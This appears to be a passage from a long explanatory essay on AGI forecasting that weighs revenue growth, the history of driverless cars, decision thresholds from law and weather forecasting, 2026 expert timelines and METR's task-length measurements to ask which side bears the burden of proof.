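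One critic made the same point using an American sandwich chain whose sales rose from $2.68 billion in 2022 to $4.2 billion in 2025. The critic said that if the trend continued, the chain's sales would overtake the American economy within 30 years. The arithmetic is wrong, because at that pace sales would reach about $375 billion a year by then, roughly a hundredth of the figure the critic gave. The example still shows that growth alone isn't enough to predict what a company is about to invent.

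The critics also argued that narrow products could earn this revenue. An AI system that makes programmers and office workers much more productive could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year without being able to do their whole jobs. Suppose, to use invented figures, that revenue would grow this fast in 80% of cases where AGI arrives by 2036 and in 30% of cases where it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then about 2.7, which would raise a 20% estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 to 40%. That is a substantial change, but it would not shift the whole burden of proof to the doubters.

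Their last argument was that investors expected slower growth. A company with $9 trillion of revenue in 2029 would be worth at least $4.6 trillion in 2026, even if buyers valued it at only one year's revenue and wanted a return of 25% a year. Anthropic was worth less than $1 trillion. A leaked company projection put its 2029 revenue at about $150 billion, and outside analysts expected between $200 billion and $241 billion in 2030 or 2031.

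This argument is evidence against a confident forecast that the trend will continue, but it is compatible with a hopeful one. By the critics' figures, investors could have given the $9 trillion outcome up to about a 22% chance (1/4.6) and still valued the company at $1 trillion.

Defenders of the revenue argument answered that growth did not need to continue forever, only until revenue was too large for narrow products to explain. One of them suggested that about $6 trillion a year would be enough to replace all the world's office and professional work, and that even $1–3 trillion with strong growth would be fairly strong evidence of AGI. These thresholds are very rough because they rest on an AI system's estimates.

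Both sides expected growth to slow and disagreed only about how sharply. If Anthropic's revenue merely doubled every year from $45 billion, it would pass $1 trillion in late 2030 and $6 trillion in 2033. If it grew by about 35% a year, it would reach only $200 billion in 2031, as one of the analysts predicted.

Among fast-growing software companies, the growth rate tends to fall by between a third and a half each time revenue doubles. If Anthropic started from tenfold growth a year and its growth rate halved with each doubling, it would reach $1 trillion in revenue in about three years. Starting from fourfold growth, it would take about six and a half years. Those software companies were far smaller, so the pattern may not hold at Anthropic's scale.

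Sceptics need to give a reason to expect a slowdown, and they can therefore point to an ordinary one. But enthusiasts also need to explain why the revenue makes AGI likely, and not just a large software industry.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have already been through a cycle of heavy investment and missed dates. In 2016 Ford said it would have fully autonomous cars in a commercial ride service by 2021. In 2017 General Motors planned to start a driverless taxi service in 2019 through its subsidiary Cruise. Neither company met its date, although the industry had spent tens of billions of dollars.

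Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022. In October 2023, one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, was already selling driverless rides in several American cities then, though someone who judged the technology by its investors' decisions might have concluded that driverless taxis were not coming. By April 2025 Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week, and by 2026 it was running a paid service at scale.

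Investment was misleading in both directions. In 2017 it made arrival by 2021 look more certain than it was, and the closure of Cruise in 2024 was better evidence about one company than about the technology. Doubters correctly predicted that the cars would miss their dates, but those who said that nobody would ever sell such rides were wrong. As with other past forecasts, the enthusiasts were better at predicting whether the technology would arrive than when. Whether it has arrived also depends on whether the definition requires a car that can drive anywhere or only a taxi that works in chosen cities.

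Both enthusiasts and doubters can cite this case in arguments about AGI, but it is only one technology. It shows that a technology can eventually succeed after large investments and missed dates, but not how often that happens.

### When the technology arrives and investors still lose

Predicting that investors will lose their money is different from predicting that the technology won't arrive. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for the internet. Wachter and Wachter put the peak of this investment at about 1.5% of American GDP, compared with 2.4% for the AI companies' forecast spending in 2026. Demand grew too slowly for the telecommunications companies to repay their debts, and two of the best-known, Global Crossing and WorldCom, went bankrupt in 2002. But the internet came to carry much of the world's communication and trade, partly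 over cables those investors had paid for.

Even if AI shares are a bubble, that does not show that AGI is far away. Someone who is right about AGI may still lose their whole investment by buying the wrong shares, or by buying the right ones too early.

Researchers in the sociology of expectations describe how promises about a technology help create the signs that seem to confirm them. A promise attracts funding, which pays for laboratories, staff and conferences. Other investors see this activity, take it as a sign that the technology is close, and invest too. Investors who copy one another add no new evidence, just as experts add none by agreeing when they have all read the same results.

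Promises can also come true because people believed them and funded the work. Doubt can have the opposite effect. In 1973 a critical report on AI research led the British government to cut funding for the field. The field then produced less in Britain, and anyone who overlooked the cuts could take the decline as proof that the critics had been right.

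## When the cost of error decides who must prove what

An investor who thinks a project will probably fail may still have good reason to fund it if success would pay enough. Similarly, it can make sense to prepare for a technology that one doubts will arrive, because being caught unprepared could be far worse than preparing unnecessarily.

### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that the technology arrives. If she prepares and it doesn't arrive, she wastes C₁, the cost of preparing. If she doesn't prepare and it does arrive, she loses C₂, which is the harm that preparation would have prevented minus what the preparation would have cost. Preparing is the better choice when the expected loss from being unprepared is larger than the expected waste:

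pC₂ > (1 − p)C₁

Rearranging gives

p > C₁/(C₁ + C₂)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. If C₁ is 1 and C₂ is 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. Suppose she faces 100 decisions like this, each about a technology with a 10% chance of arriving. If she always prepares, she wastes 1 unit in each of the roughly 90 cases where the technology doesn't arrive, for a total of about 90. If she never prepares, she loses 20 units in each of the roughly 10 cases where it does, for a total of about 200.

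Deciding whether to act on a forecast requires knowing both the cost of acting needlessly and the cost of failing to act when necessary. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives the example of an event with a 30% chance, where these costs are 20 and 80 respectively. Acting has an expected cost of 0.7 × 20, or 14, and holding back has one of 0.3 × 80, or 24, so it is better to act even though the event probably won't happen. Advocates who describe only how bad it would be to meet AGI unprepared, and critics who describe only the costs of regulation, have each made half a case.

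Weather forecasters have used a version of this rule for about a century. *Predictability and economic value* traces it to work by Ångström in 1922 and gives ice on a road as an example of the danger. Protection costs C whether or not the bad weather comes, and an unprotected user loses L if it does. She should protect herself when p is above C/L, which is the same rule with C₁ = C and C₂ = L − C. In one case of overnight snow, protection cost up to $4,000 in overtime and being unprepared would have cost about $1 million, so any chance of snow above 0.4% justified the overtime.

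### How the costs change the evidence needed

The threshold also determines how strong the evidence must be before someone acts. The Harvard law professor Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, derives the rule for regulators deciding whether to prohibit something that may be harmful. With h as the prior, and in the notation used here, a person should act when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − h)/h] × (C₁/C₂)

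The table puts invented costs on the earlier examples of the regulator and the electricity company, and adds a gambler. All three start from a 20% prior for fusion power by 2040.

| Decision | C₁ | C₂ | Action threshold | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator drafts safety rules | 1 | 20 | 5% | 0.2 |
| A gambler bets on arrival at even odds | 1 | 1 | 50% | 4 |
| An electricity company cancels its other power stations | 20 | 1 | 95% | 80 |

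The regulator can keep drafting without further evidence that fusion is coming. A doubter who wants her to stop must produce evidence that favours non-arrival by a factor of more than 5. The company should keep its other power stations unless an enthusiast produces evidence that favours arrival by a factor of more than 80. All three can hold the same forecast and still be right to ask different people for proof.

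Kaplow gives a medical example in which the harms are even more lopsided. A patient has a one-in-five chance of a dangerous illness, and a test has revealed nothing either way. If treating a healthy person does only a hundredth as much harm as treating a sick one does good, the doctor should treat the patient. By the same reasoning, a small chance of disaster may be enough to refuse a nuclear power station its licence. The rule can also protect an activity that is probably harmful. If the prior probability of harm is 80%, but a mistaken ban would do 100 times as much harm as a correct ban would do good, a regulator needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 25 before banning the activity.

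### Civil and criminal courts

In 1967 a New York judge found that a 12-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The judge acknowledged that the evidence might not prove this beyond reasonable doubt, but state law required only that his guilt be more likely than not. The boy faced up to six years in a training school. In *In re Winship* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision and held that a child accused of a crime is entitled to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

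In his concurring opinion, Justice Harlan explained the two standards by how much harm each kind of error does. In a civil suit over money, a mistaken verdict for one side is generally no worse than one for the other, so the threshold is 50%. In a criminal case, Harlan thought it far worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one. If "beyond reasonable doubt" means a probability above 90%, the action threshold implies that a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, or 19 times as bad if it means 95%.

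Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, finds the usual justifications for these standards weak. High stakes, which courts and textbooks often cite to defend the criminal standard, make it worse to acquit a guilty person as well as to convict an innocent one. If both errors become worse by the same factor, the threshold doesn't change. Kaplow adds that nobody would choose surgery by asking only whether the patient is more than 50% likely to be ill. Similarly, an examiner should want more evidence of safe driving from someone who will carry hazardous cargo than from an ordinary driver.

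Kaplow argues that the standard of proof at trial should also account for how verdicts affect people's behaviour beforehand, which the action threshold alone leaves out. A lower standard deters some harmful acts but also discourages some harmless ones, so the best standard depends on how many of each there are. Preparing for a technology is more like treating a patient or granting a licence, because whether fusion works by 2040, for example, hardly depends on whether a regulator has drafted rules for it.

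English courts use one standard for deciding what has happened and another for judging the risk of future harm. A court can consider taking a child into care if the child is "likely" to suffer significant harm. According to the UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of B (a Child) (FC)* (2013), "likely" means only a real possibility, but the facts that point to that possibility must be more probable than not. An earlier ruling, reported in The Independent's *Care order for child at risk must be based on facts*, described a possibility that a court could not sensibly ignore, given the nature and gravity of the feared harm. The gravity of the harm therefore affects how large a risk the court may act on, but, as the barristers' chambers 4PB's *Re B (Children)* explains in summarising a 2008 case, it does not affect the standard for finding facts.

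### Mistaking a reason to prepare for a forecast

In debates about AI, people often confuse these two questions. One online post starts from a chart showing exponential growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Its author argues that anyone who recommends investing heavily in AI shares must show that the trend will continue, but that anyone who doubts that a dangerous AGI is coming must show that the trend will stop.

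The probability that the trend will continue doesn't depend on what people plan to do about it. A probability of 30% may be too low to justify putting one's savings into AI shares but high enough to justify research on safety, so the post's author can sensibly avoid the shares and still worry about AGI. To argue against a precaution, a doubter needs to show only that the probability is too low to justify it, not that the trend will stop. If she fails, that is a reason to take the precaution, but it doesn't make AGI more likely.

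The opposite mistake is to conclude from "it probably won't happen" that we needn't prepare. A 2025 online essay argued that AGI by 2032 was extremely unlikely, with a chance well below 0.1%. A critic complained that almost all readers would conclude that preparing was not urgent. The author denied having argued this and said that how far ahead to prepare was a separate question. It is, because a measure that takes 20 years to put in place may have to start now even if AGI is coming in 2050. People also use "unlikely" for both a 20% chance and a 0.1% chance. If preparing costs 1 and being unprepared costs 20, preparing is justified at a 20% chance but not at 0.1%.

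*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of AGI forecasts by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, tries to correct this second mistake by comparing the situation to a plane flight. If 30% of experts say that your plane will explode and 70% say that it won't, the review argues, you should act as if there were a significant risk rather than do nothing just because the experts disagree.

This is a good argument for getting off the plane. Suppose missing the flight costs a passenger $1,000 and she values her life at $10 million. She should get off if the chance of an explosion is above about 0.01%, so a warning that implies even a 1% chance is enough. The comparison would be nearly as persuasive if 1% of experts were worried instead of 30%, because almost all its force comes from the gap between the two losses. It therefore isn't evidence that the plane will probably explode, or that AGI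 will probably arrive soon. Readers could easily take it as evidence about the date because it appears in an article about when AGI will arrive. 80,000 Hours concludes only that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility.

The passenger also has an easier decision than a government. She can avoid the danger completely by staying on the ground, and an explosion is certain to be a disaster. No precaution against AGI is as easy or as complete, and AGI could arrive without causing a disaster. C₂ must therefore be an average over the ways its arrival might go. If being unprepared causes a loss of 200 in one case out of ten and no loss in the others, C₂ is 20.

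*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares preparing for an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of progress driven by AI, to buying home insurance, which people must do before a fire starts. It separately claims that such an explosion is more likely than not this century. A reader who thinks that forecast is far too high could still accept the case for preparing, since people insure houses that will probably never burn down.

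### Objections to the rule

Preparation has its own risks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists several ways premature or badly designed AI regulation could do harm. Compliance costs could favour large companies over start-ups, and barriers to open-source development could concentrate power in a few laboratories. Rules could also block defensive uses of AI or discourage research. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

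This objection limits the rule by correcting the costs it uses. Suppose a measure costs 10 instead of 1, whether or not the technology arrives, and prevents a loss of 21 if it does. C₁ is then 10 and C₂ is 11, so the threshold rises from 5% to 48%. If the measure would make the technology's arrival more harmful, such as by leaving a dangerous technology in the hands of one careless company, it is not justified at any probability of arrival.

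Waiting may also be better than preparing now or never preparing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting on limited evidence may lead to ineffective or harmful policies, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society vulnerable. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of arriving, and that preparing needlessly means a loss of 1 while being unprepared when it arrives means a loss of 20. Preparing now has an expected loss of 0.9. Suppose also that in a year everyone will know whether the technology is coming, but that starting late would add 10 to the losses if it is. Waiting then has an expected loss of 1, so preparing now is slightly better. If starting late would add only 5, waiting has an expected loss of 0.5 and is the better choice.

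People often disagree about the costs. If C₁ is 1 and estimates of C₂ range from 5 to 50, the thresholds range from about 17% down to 2%. Someone who gives the technology a 30% chance should prepare under any of these estimates, but for someone who gives it a 10% chance, the decision depends on which estimate is right. In that case, people have to settle their disagreement about C₂ before the rule can give them an answer.

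Sarma and colleagues recommend looking for measures that are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as government expertise and the ability to test AI systems. These have a low C₁ because little of the money is wasted if AGI comes late. For tests of dangerous capabilities, they accept that being caught unprepared would be much worse than building the tests too early. They would base the response to job losses on what happens in the labour market, but note that retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up.

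Very large stakes pose a more serious problem. As C₂ grows, the threshold falls towards zero, so an advocate can defend almost any precaution by describing a large enough catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues warn that this reasoning, taken to extremes, could justify almost any level of spending on precautions.

Each extra sum spent on precaution should save more than it costs, on average. Suppose the chance of arrival is 10%. Spending 1 to prevent a loss of 21 is worthwhile, because the expected saving is 2.1. If spending another 1 would prevent a further loss of only 5, the expected saving is 0.5 and the money is better spent elsewhere. The stakes may also be large on both sides. If excessive caution would delay cures for common diseases, its cost, C₁, is large too, and by Kaplow's reasoning only the ratio of the two costs matters.

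These answers fail when the supposed loss is so large that even a tiny chance of preventing it seems to outweigh every ordinary cost. Suppose someone claims that a research programme has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing human extinction. The programme might also have a two-in-a-trillion chance of causing it. The objection defeats the rule here because the decision depends entirely on which probability is larger, and nobody can estimate them well enough to tell. The rule still works when the probability is a few per cent and rests on real evidence. With costs of 1 and 20, a forecaster who gives a technology a 10% chance could have given twice the true probability and still be right to prepare.

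## Who has to prove what about AGI timelines

At the end of 2026, forecasts of AGI range from next year to the second half of the century, and people at both ends say the other side has to prove its case.

### Forecasts made in 2026

The LEAP panel gave its latest forecast of AGI in April and May. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a demanding definition, under which a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters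 also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date is easy to misread because it applies only if AGI arrives this century. Without that condition, the chance of AGI is about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they combine the medians of two separate answers.

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately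 slows AI development by much.

Wiblin takes a position between these two in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in July. He thinks AI could plausibly do all AI research by 2028, but sees a real chance that this will take until the mid-2030s.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions. An AI system that can replace AI researchers may still be unable to do a lawyer's job, and a panel may take years to agree that AGI exists. The LEAP forecast is also older than the AI Futures Project's, and AI had almost reached another of the panel's forecasts before the survey closed. The panel had forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long they take a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, and on 8 May METR, an organisation that tests AI systems,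 published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks forecasters who have published at least two dates using similar definitions of AGI. Most of them moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, only one moved their date earlier, while several moved theirs later, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the Metaculus community. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

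In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) explained one reason for the first change. He had thought that AI might by then succeed at eight-hour programming tasks half the time. Progress that year was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not fast enough to reach that level. Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and many programmers found they could finally leave an AI agent to do a substantial project alone.

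*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming.

Doubters can reasonably suspect that these forecasters react too strongly to the news. But people who respond to evidence should sometimes move their dates later and sometimes earlier, and a group that only moved them one way would deserve more suspicion. The reported change in Kokotajlo's date is also small compared with the decades between the AI Futures Project's forecast and the median LEAP expert's.

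### Why believers in early AGI might bear the burden

The 2025 online essay that put the chance of AGI by 2032 well below 0.1% argues against relying on test scores. People design tests that current models can at least partly pass, and a program usually has to be able to mark the answers. Few tasks at work are like that. The essay adds that language models cope badly with anything unfamiliar and need far more examples than a person does. On this view, AGI requires a method that nobody has found yet, and turning it into a working system would almost certainly take more than seven years.

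In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society slowly even if research advances quickly. A program can teach itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but driverless cars took more than two decades because developers had to make each version safe before they could collect more data on the road. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy may also require experiments on people, and societies won't let AI run unlimited numbers of them. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor at length to answer them.

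The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the slow progress of driverless cars reflects how inefficiently current AI learns, which could change. It also argues that the boldest users set the pace, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. However, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about when AI will have large effects. A reader could accept it and still expect a machine that meets the LEAP definition by 2030. Their argument therefore places a heavier burden of proof on forecasts of rapid social change than on forecasts of AGI itself.

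Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, come closest to assigning the burden directly. They argue that someone who believes AGI is on the horizon must defend three claims:

- Intelligence without biology is possible, and people could recognise it.
- History follows patterns stable enough to support long-range predictions.
- Technology will keep improving exponentially.

Anyone who calls AGI inevitable must also be certain of all three, which Fisher and Severini compare to faith.

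They are right about inevitability, but a forecaster who gives AGI a 20% chance by 2039 has much less to defend. The LEAP definition concerns what a machine can do at work, so it doesn't matter whether the machine is "really" intelligent. Exponential growth only has to last until a machine meets the definition, and slower growth might be enough.

Fisher and Severini also criticise doubters who rely on simple curves. Assuming that every trend will soon flatten is as much a prediction as assuming that it will continue. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%. Internet use in the United States is now around 92%.

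### Why confident doubters might bear it instead

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that there will be no fire alarm for AGI. A fire alarm reveals a fire and also makes it socially acceptable to leave the building. He expected people who wait for a similar signal about AGI to wait too long. He described asking a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI would not do within two years. The panel fell silent before two members offered tentative answers, though they had spoken confidently about AGI being decades away.

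Yudkowsky's question is a fair test, because someone who understands AI well enough to rule out AGI for 30 years should be able to name some easier things AI won't do soon. But his argument doesn't support an early date. If the signs would look the same two years before AGI as 20 years before it, they have a likelihood ratio of 1, so neither doubters nor believers can cite the lack of an alarm as evidence.

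A critic of the 2025 essay pointed to the speed of change since 2018. Most people then would have thought it extremely unlikely that an approach known from one or two papers would, within seven years, produce programs that could pass PhD-level exams and solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems, yet it did. The critic, who doesn't expect language models to become AGI either, thought 50% was a more sensible starting estimate than below 10% for the chance that a new method reaches AGI within seven years of its first papers.

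The essay's author answered that backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, took 41 years to go from invention to its great success in image recognition, and admitted that the seven-year judgement rested on intuition. Both examples are methods that succeeded, and nobody in the exchange counted those that failed or have yet to succeed. Two cases, one of seven years and one of 41, can't justify near-certainty that the next method will be slow or a 50% chance that it will be fast.

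It is more reasonable to ask doubters why a trend would stop when it has already continued through an expected slowdown. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* argued that the length of tasks AI can do was growing about tenfold a year, but would probably grow more slowly from 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing the computation they spent on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and they couldn't keep doing so once it made up a large share of their total. In November, METR still found that task length was doubling every 3.6 months, which is equivalent to tenfold growth a year.

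Doubters have a better reason to expect a slowdown around 2030. Wiblin points out that AI companies have been taking a growing share of the world's chips from uses such as phones and games. By 2030 they may be using so many that their supply can grow only as fast as total chip production. This helps someone who expects AGI in 2045 much more than someone who has to explain why progress will stop in 2027.

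### How METR measures the length of tasks

The trend that both sides argue about most is METR's. Its staff time skilled people on software tasks, have AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve to the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in expert human time, at which the curve predicts a given rate of success. The curve has this form:

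P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵇ]

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A 27-hour horizon means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 27 hours, not that the agent itself works for 27 hours. If b is 1, the same agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 7 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes.

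In early 2025 the best models had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes, meaning they succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people that long. The horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

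A person works about 2,000 hours in a year, so going from 27-hour tasks to year-long ones takes just over six more doublings. AI would get there in the autumn of 2028 at the recent pace, or in the middle of 2030 at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. Even the later date is decades before the median LEAP forecast for AGI, so anyone who accepts both the trend and the forecast has to explain what AGI requires beyond year-long software tasks.

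Long horizons are hard to measure precisely. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the collection METR (2026) introduced in January took a person eight hours or more. Using this collection, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although METR had changed the tasks in between.

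### Objections to the graph

Soon after METR published its first graph in 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to its vertical axis. They argued that the time a person takes to do a task is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. Long multiplication is slow for people and instant for a calculator, while a toddler recognises her mother at once. This objection rules out general claims such as "AI can now do anything that takes a person a day". It is a weaker objection to comparing successive models on the same software tasks.

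In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin challenges people who treat the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. One weakness is in the graph's figures for how long tasks take humans. Wiblin notes that METR's testers are new to each piece of software, and that an employee who knew it well might in some cases need only a tenth of the time.

If that were true of every task, a 27-hour horizon would really be 2.7 hours. But a constant error only delays the trend. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so at the recent pace AI would make up the difference in a year. The error would matter more if it grew with task length.

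*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take people could change the results. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The doubling time, however, never changed by more than 10%. The true doubling time could be different if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

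The most serious objection is that METR's main tasks are unlike most work. They come with clear instructions and answers that a program can check, so companies can train models on similar tasks by trial and error. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it might not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

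METR's newer tests support this warning. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

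Internal data from OpenAI and Google suggest how large the gap may be. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with extrapolations of METR's results. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, it would equal about 18 months of progress at the recent pace. But Naam found that the gap at OpenAI was growing, which would mean that AI is improving more slowly at real research than at METR's tasks.

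OpenAI's figures still show rapid improvement. In October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For comparison, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete about 90% of three-hour tasks if b were 1. The graph is therefore good evidence that AI will soon do much longer programming tasks, but much weaker evidence about when it will do whole jobs.

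### Missing abilities that turned up in 2026

Doubters often support a late date with a list of things AI can't do. Some items on the 2025 essay's list are now out of date. The essay suggested testing language models by asking for a novel scientific discovery, and its author said in the discussion that a model able to produce new proofs from the mathematical literature would count. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture about distances between points in a plane. According to Wiblin, it was an ordinary language model without special mathematical software and used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics.

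The essay also predicted that AI agents would improve slowly. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher whom it cited, dismissed agents as "slop" in October 2025 and thought they would take another decade. Two months later he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. The essay's doubts about whether AI was economically useful also look wrong now, given how much customers pay for it.

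The doubters were right about the date in one of the essay's examples. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. More than a year later, Anthropic, which is not a typical company, reported that Claude wrote 80% of the code it added to its own software.

Other gaps between AI and human abilities remain. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put an AI manager in charge of a café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it sometimes forgot to order food, and it bought 120 eggs for a café that couldn't cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Many cafés run by people also fail, so the loss alone is weak evidence of a gap. The mistakes are better evidence because a competent human manager would rarely make them.

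Wiblin adds that agents became useful without any visible progress on the obstacles that doubters had stressed, such as a model's inability to keep learning after training. So a doubter who names a missing ability must also show that AGI needs it. Continual learning may still be essential for doing a whole job.

### Where the two sides part

Wiblin identifies four open questions that divide people who expect superintelligence around 2028 from those who think it is 15 to 25 years away. The table pairs each question with observations that should change the views of one side or the other. The example of the profitable shop is Wiblin's.

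| Question | Should move doubters | Should move believers in early AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Does training on checkable tasks improve judgement elsewhere? | An AI-run shop competes successfully with human managers | The gap between tests and real work keeps growing through 2027 |
| Do current methods lack something essential? | A model learns an unfamiliar job from a few examples | Much larger models still need thousands of examples |
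| How many skills does AI research require? | AI with ordinary judgement runs a successful research programme alone | AI writes all the code, but companies still depend on human researchers |
| Would automated research speed up progress? | Progress becomes several times faster with the same number of chips | AI does nearly all the research, but a shortage of chips holds progress back |

The dated forecasts will provide a test too. Suppose a believer gives a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and a doubter gives it 2%. Its arrival by then would favour the believer's view by a factor of 30, while its absence would favour the doubter's by a factor of only about 2.5 (98/40). A single miss should therefore make believers less confident but wouldn't refute them, whereas an arrival should make doubters abandon most of what they thought about the subject.

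### How much support each forecast needs

Davidson's formula gives a rough idea of how much evidence each forecast requires. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the chance of AGI from the start of 2027 to the end of 2032 is 6/(299 + 70 + 6), or 1.6%. Accounting for growth in research effort roughly doubles this, to about 3%. The table applies the same method to the other dates and shows how strong the evidence must be to move each prior probability to the forecast probability.

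| Forecast | Prior | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% by the end of 2032 | 3% | 31 against AGI |
| 50% by the end of 2032 | 3% | 32 for AGI |
| 20% by the end of 2039 (LEAP experts, roughly) | 7% | 3 for AGI |
| 50% by the end of 2027 (AI Futures Project, middle of its range) | 0.5% | 200 for AGI |

A different first-year chance would change these numbers, but on this prior, the essay's near-certainty that AGI won't arrive by 2032 needs about as much support as a claim that the chance is even. The essay gives good reasons to doubt that test scores measure intelligence, and some evidence that larger language models bring diminishing returns. But it doesn't offer evidence that is 31 times as likely if AGI doesn't arrive by 2032 as if it does. Several of its observations about weak agents and missing discoveries were true in 2025, but they would probably have been true then even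 if AGI were coming in 2031.

The AI Futures Project needs much stronger evidence for its date, and it has some. For nearly all of the field's history, no AI could do a day or more of skilled programming, but some AI almost certainly could in the year before AGI. The existence of such AI now rules out most of the dates the prior allowed for, but it can't distinguish AGI in 2027 from AGI in 2040, because such AI would exist in every year between. If AGI were certain to arrive in the next 20 years, with each year equally likely, the chance of it arriving in 2027 would be 5%.

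Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to get from 5% to 50%. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) highlights METR's finding that no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration had yet appeared.

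Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement of facts they can't see. In a separate evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

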